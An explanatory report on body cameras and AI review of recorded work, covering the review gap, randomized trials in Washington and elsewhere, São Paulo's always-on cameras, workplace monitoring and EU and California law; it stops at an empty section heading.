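# Continuous AI-analyzed recording of human work: effects on oversight and power

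## What continuous recording and AI review of work involve

Continuous recording of work means filming or taping people as they do their jobs, with cameras and microphones that they wear or that their employer installs around them. Police officers wear cameras on their chests, trucking companies mount them in the cab facing the driver, and some hospitals run recorders in the operating room. In the past, people watched very little of these recordings, since an hour of video takes about an hour to watch. AI review, meaning software that transcribes, classifies or scores recorded work in place of a human reviewer or before one, can now process every recording soon after it arrives.

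Police body cameras are the best-studied example. Henry, Rojek and colleagues surveyed US police and sheriffs' departments in 2025 for *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (2026), and 91.6% of the 699 that answered had a camera program. Federal surveys put the share at 47% in 2016 and 62% in 2020. Only 28% of the departments approached in 2025 replied, and those with cameras had more reason to reply, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. Only 20 departments, about 3% of those with cameras, had adopted AI review.

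### From capture to consequence

Suppose an officer stops a driver late at night over a broken tail light, searches the car without giving a reason, and swears when the driver objects. The search turns up nothing, and the driver goes home with a warning.

Whether a police body camera captures an event depends on how recording starts. With wearer-activated recording, the officer, or in some systems a remote operator, switches the camera on. Always-on cameras, including some that São Paulo's police have used, record the whole shift without any action by the wearer. This avoids the gaps that occur when an officer presses the button late or forgets, but it leaves officers little privacy between calls and requires the department to store many more hours of footage.

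A good deal of footage is missing when police officers have to turn their body-worn cameras on and off themselves. The NYC Comptroller's *NYPD’s Oversight of the Body-Worn Camera Program* (2025) reports that the police department could not find any recordings for 4,319 of more than 12,000 emergency dispatches, or 36%. Officers had started late or stopped early in 18% of the almost 8,000 recordings that did exist. The 36% may include calls that no officer had to record, since the comptroller also advised the department to leave such calls out of its own checks. A much smaller audit by Philadelphia's Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) covered 32 incidents in one police district and found the appropriate footage for 73% of the incidents that required it.

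If the officer in the invented stop pressed the button, the recording goes to a server at the end of the shift. In the survey by Henry and colleagues, 72.2% of respondents kept their footage with an outside cloud service. The footage custodian is whoever stores the recordings and decides who may see, copy or delete them. Rented storage can split that role between the company, which holds the files, and the department, which sets the permissions.

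Software then processes the file. Truleo, a US company that sells AI review to police departments, analyzes the audio of every recording and flags stretches of footage that may show a broken rule or some other notable event. Departments pay around $50,000 a year, ProPublica reported, and supervisors choose what to flag from a fixed list that includes profanity, interrupting civilians, using force and muting the camera. The swearing in the invented stop would probably be flagged, but the unexplained search might only lower the officer's professionalism score, which depends partly on how much officers explain to the people they stop.

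Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, point out that the AI tools researchers have studied in police work use only the audio track. Such tools might miss a silent shove. Mustafa and Husain built an experimental alternative that also analyzes the picture. One model divides the recording into chapters. Another lists the events in each chapter with start and end times, states by role who did what to whom, and attributes each line of speech to an officer or a member of the public. A language model then sorts the events into 16 types, such as handcuffing or Taser use. Because each event has a time interval, a reviewer can check it against the few seconds of the recording that should support it. Mustafa and Husain propose this human check as the last stage but have not tested it.

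In a department that uses such software today, a sergeant then opens the flag, watches some or all of the clip and decides what to do. If nothing wrong happened in the footage, the sergeant may dismiss it as a false flag. Otherwise, the officer may get an informal talk or face a formal investigation. The driver can also be affected, because they may need the recording to support a complaint, or a prosecutor may use it as evidence.

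Truleo's software sends some of its output directly to officers rather than to their sergeant, automatically emailing them after encounters it rates as highly professional. Michael D. White, a criminologist running trials of the product in Arizona, says in Arnold Ventures' *Can AI Improve the Use of Police Body-Worn Cameras?* that officers knew what to say to earn the email and that some had begun to explain themselves more. White was giving an impression five months into a two-year project, and Arnold Ventures, which funds the research, has also put money into Truleo.

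### The review gap

The review gap is the difference between the footage recorded and the small share that anyone examines. A randomized trial run by London's Metropolitan Police in 2014 and 2015 provides an unusually full count of the footage from one modest program. *Police, Camera, Evidence* (Grossmith, Owens and colleagues, 2015) reports that the force assigned cameras to 814 officers in emergency response teams, of whom 649 received one. Over the year, these officers made 48,281 recordings totaling 12,212 hours and tagged 28% of the clips as possible evidence. Of the officers with cameras, 6% uploaded nothing and about a quarter averaged fewer than five clips a month.

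Watching all of the trial's footage would take one person about seven years, at eight hours a day and 220 days a year. London then announced plans to buy around 20,000 cameras. At the trial's rate per officer, these would record about 376,000 hours a year, enough to occupy more than 200 people full time. The real figure would be higher, because the ten boroughs joined the trial in stages. The Policing Project's *Rethinking Response Part Two* puts the archive of Axon, the leading US supplier of body cameras, at more than 100 petabytes, or over 5,000 years of video.

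White puts the share of footage that people watch at "often under 5%". In Police Magazine, an author who works for Truleo put it at less than 1%, though Truleo sells a remedy for unwatched footage and benefits from a low figure. Neither gave a count to support the estimate, but the rules for supervisors make a very low share plausible. New York tells its precinct sergeants to pick five of their officers' videos at random each month and fill in a worksheet on them. Auditors asked for 165 months' worth of these inspections, and the department could not produce 87 of them, according to the NYC Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage*.

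The average matters less than how people choose footage, which is mostly not at random. Complaints and incidents drive review, as Mustafa and Husain describe it. If the driver in the invented stop files a complaint, somebody will very likely watch the recording. If he doesn't, probably nobody will, since there was no arrest or use of force to draw attention to it. The review gap is therefore widest for encounters that leave no other trace, including those in which the person affected doesn't expect a complaint to achieve anything.

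### Why recording might change behavior

The usual argument that cameras improve conduct comes from the economics of crime, and Gary Becker gave it its standard form in 1968. People weigh what they gain from breaking a rule against what they expect to lose. For a recorded worker the expected loss is

expected cost of misconduct = chance of review × chance of detection × penalty

where the chance of detection means the chance that a reviewer, human or software, recognizes the misconduct in footage under review.

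An invented example shows why AI review could matter even if the software is mediocre. Suppose people review 1% of footage and spot 90% of the misconduct in it, so they catch 0.9% of all misconduct. Now suppose software reviews all the footage but spots only half of the misconduct, and busy supervisors act on just a tenth of its correct flags. Then 5% of misconduct has consequences, which is more than five times the share under human review, even if supervisors act on everything the human reviewers catch. If the penalty is ten days' pay, the expected penalty for one act of misconduct rises from about a tenth of a day's pay to half a day's.

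In this example the software loses its advantage only if supervisors act on fewer than 1.8% of the correct flags, but false flags can lower the share they act on. If 10 stops in every 1,000 involve misconduct, and the software finds half of those but wrongly flags 5% of the 990 clean stops, the supervisor receives 5 correct flags and about 50 false ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is then about 9%, and a sergeant who has to open eleven clips to find one real problem may soon stop opening them. Tests on real police footage find errors common enough to make this a practical worry.

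Unrecorded encounters cannot be reviewed, so if 36% go unrecorded, as in the New York sample, the 5% falls to 3.2%. It falls further if officers are more likely to leave the camera off when they are about to misbehave. But the 1% for human review is an average over stops that draw complaints and stops that do not. An officer who expects no complaint has almost no chance of human review, so for that officer the move to AI review is a much larger change than the averages suggest.

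The formula also assumes that workers know the odds, but in practice they act on what they believe the odds are. Officers in the London trial told interviewers that they felt self-conscious on camera and obliged to apply the letter of the law in case someone reviewed the footage later, so cameras also deter some leniency. Software extends the same pressure to whatever its makers and buyers decide to count, whether or not it matters much. Software that counts profanity, for example, would count an officer's swearing while pulling someone out of a burning car. Cameras may also restrain members of the public who know they are being recorded, even if no one reviews the footage. Field trials so far have found inconsistent effects from place to place, roughly as one would expect if departments differ in how much they record and how much of the footage anyone examines.

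### Who records, who interprets, who may see, who can contest

The same chain operates in workplaces very different from a patrol car. In 2026 Burger King announced the rollout of Patty, an AI assistant in workers' headsets that tracks whether cashiers say please and thank you (KESQ, *Your boss is watching you*, 2026). At Nissan's plant in Canton, Mississippi, AI cameras measure the angles of workers' joints and compare each person's movements with a preferred sequence that the company calls the "golden cycle", according to Carscoops' *Nissan’s AI Cameras Now Watch How American Factory Workers Bend And Walk*. We can compare such different cases by asking four questions about each.

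In New York, the officer operating the camera largely decides what is recorded, while at Nissan the employer decides, and the cameras run whether or not workers want them to. Whoever controls the recording also controls how it is later used. Nissan first considered its system for training and efficiency, and later found that it could also identify movements likely to cause injury. The company now says the system contributed to about $34 million in health and safety savings. Carscoops repeats the company's figure without a breakdown.

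Supervisors sometimes interpret the footage, but increasingly model providers do. A model provider is the company that builds or runs the AI model that interprets the footage or trains on it. Truleo's customers choose which behaviors to flag from a list that Truleo drew up using its own data on what leads to violence. At Canton, managers and engineers look into what the software flags, and they may coach the worker, assign other jobs or rebuild the workstation. People can interpret the same footage differently, as when a supervisor blames the worker for a problem caused by the height of the bench.

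Access to a recording depends on who holds it, and even a formal right to see it can take months to exercise. New Yorkers can request body-camera footage under the state's Freedom of Information Law. Between 2020 and 2024, the police department failed to respond within 25 business days to 85% of 5,427 such requests, and it took an average of 133 business days, or about six months, to grant or deny one.

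Mustafa and Husain consider police use of video AI acceptable only if people can trace each AI-generated claim to the footage, see where the system fails, and challenge the result. Attributing an officer's words to the driver in a transcript is a small technical error, but it has large effects because it changes who is on record as having said them. The person with the most reason to object often never learns that software has produced a record. The accounts of Patty and the Canton cameras don't mention any way for a cashier or an assembly worker to dispute what the system reports.

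### The default legal position of a recorded employee

In the European Union, footage of an identifiable worker is personal data under the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 25, 2018. An employer needs a lawful ground for recording. Consent is seldom enough because employees can rarely refuse freely, so employers tend to invoke a legitimate interest such as safety, which they must weigh against the interests of the people they film. They must also tell workers about the recording and its purpose, collect only what that purpose requires, and assess the risks beforehand if the monitoring is likely to be intrusive. Workers can demand a copy of their data. With some exceptions, they also have a right not to be subject to decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing. If an exception rests on a contract or their own consent, they can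 still insist on human intervention and contest the decision. Member states may add stricter rules for employment. A separate directive covers police footage used for law enforcement.

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of AI to infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines run up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a tone of voice, and the European Commission's guidelines exclude software that analyzes only written text. The Act does not count fatigue or pain as emotions, so the ban does not apply to a camera that detects drowsiness in truck drivers.

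The United States has no general federal law on filming employees at work, which leaves the matter mainly to the states. California went furthest in 2026. ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reported that Newsom signed several workplace AI laws on September 30, after vetoing an earlier version of one of the bills the year before. Three of the laws concern recorded work.

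SB 947 governs discipline and dismissal and takes effect on July 1, 2027. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, forbids employers to rely *solely* on an automated system for these decisions, though news accounts described it as a ban on relying on AI to fire people. An employer that relies *primarily* on such a system must have a person corroborate the result, notify the employee in writing, and, on request, describe the employee's data that the system used. The corroboration can use the same data that produced the output, so a manager who watches the flagged clip and agrees with the flag has probably done enough. An employer that claims to have relied mainly on something else doesn't have to give notice, but it must prove the claim in a legal dispute. The penalty is $500 per violation, and a union contract can waive the law if it provides its own protection from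 algorithmic management. The law covers cities and counties, and therefore police departments.

Lawmakers weakened the bill as they amended it. Earlier drafts, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of their data and, at one stage, the right to sue. The final version gives them a description instead of a copy and leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors.

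AB 1883 and AB 1331 set no starting date, so they take effect on January 1, 2027, under the general California rule explained in *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, by the law firm Wiley. AB 1883 prohibits AI surveillance tools that recognize or predict a person's emotional state or collect neural data (GovBuddy, *AB 1883*, 2026). Unlike the EU ban, it is not limited to biometric data, so it may cover software that works from a transcript. Truleo's product, for example, picks out officers who show "high composure" with an angry member of the public. California's courts or its Labor Commissioner would have to decide whether that is an inference about an emotional state. AB 1331 is even narrower and, as enacted, forbids employers to monitor employees in workplace bathrooms, with or without AI, and lets employees leave recording devices outside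 (GovBuddy, *AB 1331*, 2026).

None of the three laws stops an employer from filming a shop floor all day and scoring what workers do there. Employers can apparently still lawfully count a cashier's pleases and thank-yous or measure how far an assembly worker bends. This gap in the law is the main complaint of *Bossware Comes to California*, an October 2026 report from a coalition of research and labor organizations. *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?* (Lansing, 2026) summarizes its evidence, which comes from 25 California workers in jobs from health care and warehousing to software and cleaning. Some lost their jobs because of such systems and could not find out whom to ask about it. These accounts, which advocates collected, can show what kinds of harm occur but not how common they are, though the report concludes that the practice is widespread. The coalition wants employees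 to have the right to know when such tools are in use, correct the data, and appeal. SB 947 gives a dismissed worker the contact details of a person who can explain the decision, but no right to have anyone reconsider it.

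## Washington, DC: body cameras tested in a randomized trial

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department ran a randomized trial of body cameras in 2015 and 2016 with 2,224 officers, more than any earlier trial had included. The officers with cameras used force and received complaints about as often as the officers without them. Departments that buy cameras often change their training or rules at the same time, and assigning the cameras at random made it possible to separate the effect of the cameras from the effect of such changes.

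### The design

A city law required every officer to have a camera by the end of 2016. The cameras arrived in batches, so the researchers used a lottery to decide which officers had to wait. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock describe the trial in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. Two of the three were city employees. Yokum directed The Lab @ DC, a research team in the mayor's office, and Ravishankar also worked for the police chief. To limit their own discretion, the researchers published an analysis plan before they had the full results, and two teams ran the statistics separately.

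The trial covered officers up to the rank of sergeant who patrolled or staffed a police station, plus some special units, and none of them could opt out. In most districts, the researchers paired officers who were similar in beat, sex, race, length of service and past use of force, then randomly gave a camera to one officer in each pair. Across the trial, 1,189 officers got a camera and 1,035 did not. Officers activated the cameras themselves, but had to start recording as soon as a dispatcher sent them to a call or they began any police action of their own.

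The last district got its cameras in May 2016, and the officers assigned to wait began to receive theirs that December, so the researchers could compare the two groups in every district for 212 days. The officers largely kept to their groups. Those with cameras uploaded about 663 videos a year each, a figure that *Errata On Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019)* corrects from 665, and the videos averaged 11 minutes. Those without cameras uploaded about 14, mostly very short. Because a few officers crossed over, the researchers compared everyone according to the lottery result, whether or not they wore a camera. This keeps the two groups comparable but slightly understates any effect of the camera itself.

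### The results

The researchers took use-of-force data from reports that officers must file about themselves, complaint data from both the department and an independent city office, and data on arrests and the outcomes of charges in court from police records. The table shows five of the main results for the 1,922 officers in the seven police districts, the group the researchers chose in advance for their main analysis. The rates and differences come from the study's *Supplementary Materials* (2019), and the ranges are calculated from the standard errors published there.

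| Outcome, per 1,000 officers per year | Without cameras | Difference with cameras | 95% range | Range as a share of the rate without cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reported force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 | −12% to +30% |
| Serious force | 36 | +14 | −14 to +41 | −38% to +114% |
| Complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 | −9% to +49% |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | 1,417 | −128 | −671 to +416 | −47% to +29% |
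| Charges prosecuted | 33,139 | +2,422 | −2,738 to +7,582 | −8% to +23% |

The 95% range covers the effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Every range in the table includes zero, so chance alone could have produced each difference. The same is true of the other outcomes in the main comparison, including traffic tickets and assaults on officers. Adjusting for officers' length of service, sex, race and earlier record raised the estimated increase in use-of-force incidents to 133, which is still not statistically significant.

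Yokum and colleagues describe the effects as very small and the sample as large enough to detect small ones, but the first description fits better than the second. As a rule of thumb, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times its standard error, which here means a change of about 30% in force or 40% in complaints. The trial is therefore strong evidence against the dramatic fall that many advocates of cameras expected, but it could easily have missed a 10% fall in force.

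The trial's pilot shows how misleading a smaller study can be. Using data from 503 officers in two districts, researchers estimated in September 2016 that cameras had cut use of force by 28% and raised complaints by 52%. Neither estimate was significant at the 5% level. In the full trial, the estimated effect on force changed from a decrease to an increase, and the estimate for complaints shrank by more than half.

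One reason for buying cameras is that footage should settle disputes between an officer and a complainant. For every 1,000 officers without cameras, investigators left about 48 complaints a year unresolved because they lacked the facts. The rate for officers with cameras was 8 lower, but with a standard error of 14, the estimate is too imprecise to show whether footage helped. The court figures are limited because the police data followed only the charge made at arrest. If prosecutors reduced a felony to a misdemeanor, the records showed the felony as not prosecuted.

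### Why the cameras seemed to do nothing

The simplest explanation is that the cameras had no effect. Officers and the public may have stopped noticing them, or strong emotions during a confrontation may have outweighed any concern about being recorded. Several other explanations allow for a real effect, and the researchers could check only some of them.

Officers with and without cameras worked side by side. On about a third of calls every officer had a camera, on another third none did, and on the rest some did. An officer without a camera therefore had a colleague's camera nearby on roughly half of their calls. If the effect depends only on whether a camera is present, the trial would have captured only about half of it, because it compared officers who always had a camera present with officers who had one present half the time. Under that assumption, the largest reduction compatible with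 the data rises from 12% to about 21% for use of force and from 9% to about 16% for complaints.

Cameras might also have changed behavior across the whole department, including among officers who never encountered one on a call. In that case, use of force and complaints should have dropped in both groups after the cameras arrived. Yokum and colleagues plotted both measures over time for each district and saw no such drop. This is evidence against a large department-wide effect, but the check was informal because, as the errata note states, the plots were not backed by a statistical test. According to the analysis plan, written beforehand, a null result would not show whether the cameras were ineffective or every officer in the city already behaved as if on film.

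CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras*, from a US Justice Department catalog of evaluations, includes a randomized trial in Boston that found this kind of spillover. Officers without cameras whose district colleagues wore them drew fewer complaints than officers in districts with no cameras. Washington had no camera-free districts, so its trial could not make this comparison.

Washington's police may also have had less to improve than others. The Justice Department found a pattern of excessive force there in the late 1990s, and the city agreed to reforms in 2001 that federal officials supervised until 2008. According to an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), a 2015 audit found the reforms still in place. A trial in one city cannot test whether cameras would do more in a department with worse practices. The closest available check was a comparison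 of Washington's seven districts, which varied considerably in how often officers used force and drew complaints. The effects were small and insignificant in all seven.

The public's phones and security cameras may already have had whatever effect filming has on officers. The researchers tested this by looking at police use of force at night, when fewer other cameras would be filming, and again found no effect from body cameras. They had not planned this test in advance, and its estimate was imprecise.

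The trial could also have missed an effect if officers often failed to press the record button. Yokum and colleagues infer that officers followed the rules, because on 98% of days in 2016 those with cameras made at least as many videos as there were calls for them to record. That is a fairly weak test, since two or three officers at one call can each make a video, and the extra videos can offset calls that nobody recorded. New York's auditors looked for footage of individual dispatches and could not find it for 36% of them.

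The cameras may also have changed what officers reported. Officers who know that footage exists have a reason to report a shove they would otherwise have left out. Reported force could then rise while actual force stayed the same or fell. The trial could not distinguish a change in reporting from a change in force, because its only measure of force was the officers' own reports.

Serious uses of force, such as shootings and head strikes, led the public to demand cameras. They were too rare for the trial to reliably detect a moderate effect on them, and no reanalysis can change that. Officers without cameras had 36 such incidents per 1,000 officers a year, or about 19 in their seven months. Even if cameras had prevented a third of these incidents, the trial would probably not have shown it. The Lab @ DC's *Conclusions* therefore leave open the possibility that cameras affect events too rare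 for the effect to show up in an average.

The last explanation is that hardly anyone watched the footage, but there is no evidence either way. The researchers did not publish how much footage supervisors reviewed, and they did not consider a lack of review as an explanation. Given the volume, supervisors probably reviewed only a small share. An officer recorded about 120 hours a year (663 videos of 11 minutes each), so watching all the footage from the roughly 1,000 district officers with cameras would take more than 70 people working full time.

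The cameras did not reduce the use of force, and a low share of reviewed footage would explain this result less well than the others. Officers must report force, and those reports prompt review, so force is probably among the behaviors most likely to be reviewed. Perhaps officers expected reviewers to find their force justified, or weren't thinking about reviewers at all.

### The other trials

The hopes for body cameras that the Washington trial disappointed came largely from Rialto, a small city in California. From February 2012 to February 2013, Rialto ran what was probably the first randomized trial of the cameras. The researchers randomized nearly 1,000 shifts rather than the 54 officers, so the same officer wore a camera on some days and not on others. Officers used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. Complaints fell by about 90% from the year before,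 but there were too few on either kind of shift for the trial to show a difference between them. This design is prone to spillover too, because an officer who learns caution on a camera day may well keep it the next day.

London's trial of 2,060 officers randomized whole teams, which should have reduced the mixing of officers with and without cameras. The camera teams drew 33% fewer allegations from the public. The two trials' results on complaints differ, since Washington's range extends only to a 9% fall, or about 16% after allowing for shared calls. But London's 33% is an estimate, and the true effect could be smaller.

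Barak Ariel, who had worked on the Rialto trial, then repeated its design with colleagues in ten trials involving about 2,100 officers from eight police forces in Britain and the United States. In *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* (Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues, 2016), they reported that cameras had no overall effect on police use of force, which rose at some sites and fell at others. They also reported that assaults on officers were more frequent on camera shifts, and suggested that officers who feel watched may hesitate to take control of a situation.

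Later trials had equally mixed results. According to CrimeSolutions, complaints fell in Boston, New York and Phoenix but not in Milwaukee. Use of force fell in Boston and in Birmingham, England, but rose in Phoenix.

*Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020), a systematic review for the Campbell Collaboration, is the fullest attempt to combine the studies. It pooled 30 of them, including Washington's. Officers with cameras drew 16.6% fewer complaints, with a range from 30.0% fewer to 0.7% fewer. They used force 6.8% less often, but the range ran from 19.5% less to 7.9% more, so the studies do not establish that cameras reduce force. Washington's result for force is consistent with the pooled result, while its result for complaints is at the unfavorable end of the range.

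Even the fall in complaints is hard to interpret. Officers may behave better, or people may complain less about the same behavior, for example because an officer at the front desk offers to show them the video. Lum and colleagues could not tell which. They also thought spillover had probably affected many of the studies, which would make cameras look less effective than they are.

Newer syntheses have not changed the estimates much. Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, pooled 18 American studies of police reforms, 10 of them on cameras. Force was 11% lower and complaints 18% lower after the reforms, but neither fall was statistically significant. The only statistically significant fall was in two camera trials whose participants had volunteered, where force and complaints together fell by 31%. In the ten studies with compulsory participation,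 the fall was about 8%. Volunteers may be more willing to switch their cameras on, and Washington's officers had no choice about taking part. But Jefferys and colleagues note that, with only two volunteer trials, the gap could be due to chance.

The most recent overview of how body cameras affect court outcomes is *Body-worn cameras* (2021) from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, which updated it on October 1, 2026. It draws on a separate review of 12 studies and reports no significant effect on charging, convictions or guilty pleas. Studies with weaker designs found larger effects. Most of the 12 could not show whether anyone had used the footage in a case, so a null result might mean that video does not help prosecutors, or that they never received it.

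### Officer discretion

Ariel and colleagues reexamined their ten trials to find out why force had gone up in some places and down in others. They had instructed officers to record all encounters with the public on camera shifts and none on other shifts, but officers at some sites used their own judgment. Officers used force 37% less often on camera shifts than on other shifts at sites where they followed the instructions, and 71% more often at sites where they chose when to record.

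This fits deterrence, since an officer who controls when the camera records can avoid filming the worst moments. But deterrence doesn't obviously explain why force would rise above the level without cameras. Officers who start recording only when an encounter is going badly may aggravate it, because the other person sees this as a threat.

The comparison between groups of sites is weaker evidence than a randomized trial, because Ariel and colleagues grouped the sites afterwards by whether officers had followed the instructions. Cameras were randomly assigned to shifts, so the comparison between shifts at any one site is fair. But a police force whose officers record as instructed probably also supervises them more closely in other ways, and that supervision may be what limits the use of force when officers know they are being filmed. The cause could also run the other way, because officers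 in a violent neighborhood have less time to think about operating a camera. And with ten trials split into groups, each group has only a few, so one unusual site can change the result a lot.

Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern in their larger set of studies, where cameras seemed more likely to reduce force in departments that tightly restricted officers' choice about recording. This evidence has the same weakness, because departments choose their own rules. Washington does not fit the pattern. Its rules were strict and its officers apparently recorded a great deal, yet force did not fall. A randomized test would assign strict and loose recording rules by chance. Always-on cameras, such as those in São Paulo, offer another way to study the question because they remove officers' choice.

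Across these studies, giving officers cameras has probably reduced complaints by about a sixth on average and has had no consistent effect on force. The trials varied who wore a camera, and none randomized how much of the footage anyone watched, so they can't show whether the review gap explains the weak and uneven results. Testing that would take a trial in which all the officers have cameras and only the review differs. *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera review?* describes trials like this of AI review in two Arizona departments.

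## São Paulo: police cameras that recorded the whole shift

In 2021 the Military Police of São Paulo state, Brazil's largest police force, began equipping whole units with always-on cameras. Police killings then fell by about half in the areas with cameras, compared with areas that had not yet received them. But on-duty officers killed 649 people in 2024, up from 256 in 2022, even though the cameras still recorded continuously.

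The Military Police's 80,000 officers do ordinary police work such as patrolling the streets, answering emergency calls and making arrests, while the separate Civil Police investigates crimes. Police killed 867 people in the state in 2019, more than three-quarters as many as in the entire United States. The Washington trial could show little about serious force because it was too rare there, but killings in São Paulo were common enough to measure.

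### How the program worked

The force began studying cameras in 2014 and ran pilots in 2016 and 2018, and the governor approved a large program in early 2019. *Body-Worn Cameras and Racial Disparities in Police Violence* (Fagundes, Monteiro and colleagues, 2025) describes the rollout as an intensive treatment, in which every street-level officer in a chosen unit wore a camera that stayed on for the entire shift. The launch in June 2021 covered 18 major units, ten of them in the metropolitan region around the state capital. Two more waves followed in February and April 2022.

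São Paulo's program had about 3,100 cameras by June 2021 and took more than another year to reach roughly 10,200. Toledo, Jesus Filho and colleagues (2025), in *“Body cams” e os operadores do direito*, count 2,500 cameras delivered that June, on top of 585 from a pilot in 2020. NEV-USP (2024), the University of São Paulo's center for research on violence, counts 3,125 by that month and dates the contract for another 7,000 to September 2021. Fagundes and colleagues incorrectly write that 10,200 cameras went out in June 2021.

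The camera made a "routine" video throughout the shift, but officers still had to press a button at an incident to make an "intentional" one (NEV-USP, 2024). If an officer forgot, the camera still recorded the routine video.

The rules also required supervisors to review their subordinates' footage regularly and encouraged them to point out good conduct as well as errors. They can't have watched much of it, since the program's 10,125 cameras, if each recorded one eight-hour shift a day, would have produced 81,000 hours of footage daily, more than six times what London's officers recorded in their trial year. The requirement probably worked mainly because officers knew that a superior might watch their footage.

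### Measuring the effect

The police did not assign the cameras at random, so Fagundes and colleagues used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in places that adopted something with the change in places that had not yet adopted it. As an invented example, suppose police killed ten people in one group of precincts in the year before the cameras arrived and four in the year after, while deaths in similar precincts without cameras fell from eight to six. The drop of two in the comparison group evidently had some other cause, so the estimated effect of the cameras is four of the six fewer deaths in the first group.

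The real calculation applies the same logic to many more places and dates. Fagundes and colleagues counted the people killed by police in each Civil Police precinct in two-month periods from April 2020 to August 2022, when the last areas got cameras, leaving no comparison group. They adjusted for each precinct's usual level of killings and for rises and falls common to all precincts, then measured the remaining change that coincided with the arrival of cameras.

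Precincts got cameras in waves, so the standard version of the method partly compares precincts that got them later with precincts that already had them. This distorts the result if the effect grows or fades with time. Fagundes and colleagues therefore relied on a newer estimator that avoids such comparisons, and ran the standard one as a check. The two gave broadly similar results for killings.

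Before the cameras, police killed an average of 0.386 people per precinct every two months. The cameras lowered that by 0.200, or 51.8%, which amounts to an estimated 183 fewer deaths a year across all precincts in the sample. Killings of Black people fell by 71.8%, from a higher starting point, while the smaller fall for White people was not statistically significant. Deaths fell by 67.9% in precincts where police had previously killed more people than the median, and the cameras had no effect in precincts with few killings. This may partly explain why cameras changed so little in Washington.

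Officers with cameras do not seem to have reduced killings simply by avoiding people. Arrests held steady, and officers recorded 12.6% more incidents in areas with cameras. Reports of theft rose by 17.4%, and reports of domestic violence roughly doubled. Officers enter these incidents themselves, so some of the increase probably reflects fuller reporting rather than more work. Fagundes and colleagues suggest that officers on camera feared being accused of ignoring a case.

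### How far to trust the estimate

Difference-in-differences assumes that, without cameras, killings in the two groups of precincts would have followed parallel trends. This can't be observed, but researchers can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. Fagundes and colleagues estimated the gap between the groups in each two-month period before the cameras arrived. The estimates were noisy, and the gap was widening slightly as killings in the precincts about to get cameras rose relative to the others. If that trend had continued, the method would have understated the cameras' benefit.

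A temporary spike in violence would look the same, however, and a spike tends to subside with or without cameras. This is a real concern because the police sent the first cameras to units with high levels of violence. Headquarters announced the list of units about eight months before the cameras went into use, so a spike in the last few months before then could not have put a unit on the list. An unusually bad year before the announcement still could have.

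Officers might also have shifted incidents across a boundary, for example by recording them in a neighboring area without cameras, but dropping the precincts near such boundaries left the estimates stable. The size of the effect is less certain. With monthly instead of two-monthly counts, the estimated fall was 36.4% overall and 44.5% for Black victims, and with the preferred estimator the fall in the number of deaths was no longer statistically significant. Each precinct has so few killings per month that noise is unavoidable. A fall of between a third and a half seems a fair estimate.

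A raw comparison in a report by OAB SP, the state bar association, points the same way. Between 2019 and 2022, deaths fell by 76.2% in battalions with cameras and by 33.3% in those without. The drop in battalions without cameras means that something else was also reducing killings. According to the bar association, the cameras came with a stronger disciplinary system and a clear message from the high command that it would not tolerate violence. The pandemic had also changed how people and police interacted.

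In Santa Catarina, a southern state, a study of 450 officers in five battalions also found benefits, with 61.2% fewer violent actions by police, according to Livres (2022), a Brazilian political movement. Fagundes and colleagues note that the drop there came from low-risk encounters, which suggests that cameras kept ordinary stops from escalating. In São Paulo, by contrast, they found no clear change in how often people resisted or insulted officers, so they attribute the fall there to police restraint. They also cite research on cameras in Rocinha, a large favela in Rio de Janeiro, on the danger that officers with cameras withdraw from encounters. *Impacto do uso das câmeras operacionais* (2025), another difference-in-differences study of São Paulo's battalions, found fewer deaths where officers wore cameras and describes this as consistent with the results from both states.

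### Killings rise again

The table shows the number of people killed each year by on-duty Military Police officers. The figures come from *As câmeras corporais na Polícia Militar do Estado de São Paulo* (2025), by the Fórum Brasileiro de Segurança Pública, a Brazilian research organization that works on policing.

| Year | People killed | State of the camera program |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 716 | Governor approves the program |
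| 2020 | 659 | Pilot with 585 cameras |
| 2021 | 430 | Launch in June |
| 2022 | 256 | Expansion to about 10,000 cameras |
| 2023 | 353 | Always-on cameras still in use, budget cut |
| 2024 | 649 | Always-on cameras still in use, contract for replacements |

The number of people killed by officers rose by 153.5% from 2022 to 2024. Officers killed 2.3 people per 1,000 arrests in 2022 and 5.3 in 2024, so more arrests alone do not explain the rise. The work also became more dangerous for the police, with killings of on-duty officers rising by 133%, to 14 in 2024. But that is about eight more officers killed, compared with 393 more people killed by officers.

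The rise began when Tarcísio de Freitas, who had questioned the value of the cameras during his campaign, became governor in January 2023. His government cut the camera budget by 35% that year, from R$152 million to R$97.6 million, according to Conectas' *UOL series exposes manipulation of Military Police body cam footage* (2024). Conectas, a human rights organization, produced the series with the news site UOL.

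In July 2023, after a police soldier was killed on the coast near Santos, the force launched Operation Escudo ("shield"), in which officers killed 28 people. By April 2024, this and a second operation there had killed at least 84 people, according to the news outlet Brasil de Fato. When people complained of torture and summary executions, the governor said he didn't care.

### New cameras and the Supreme Court

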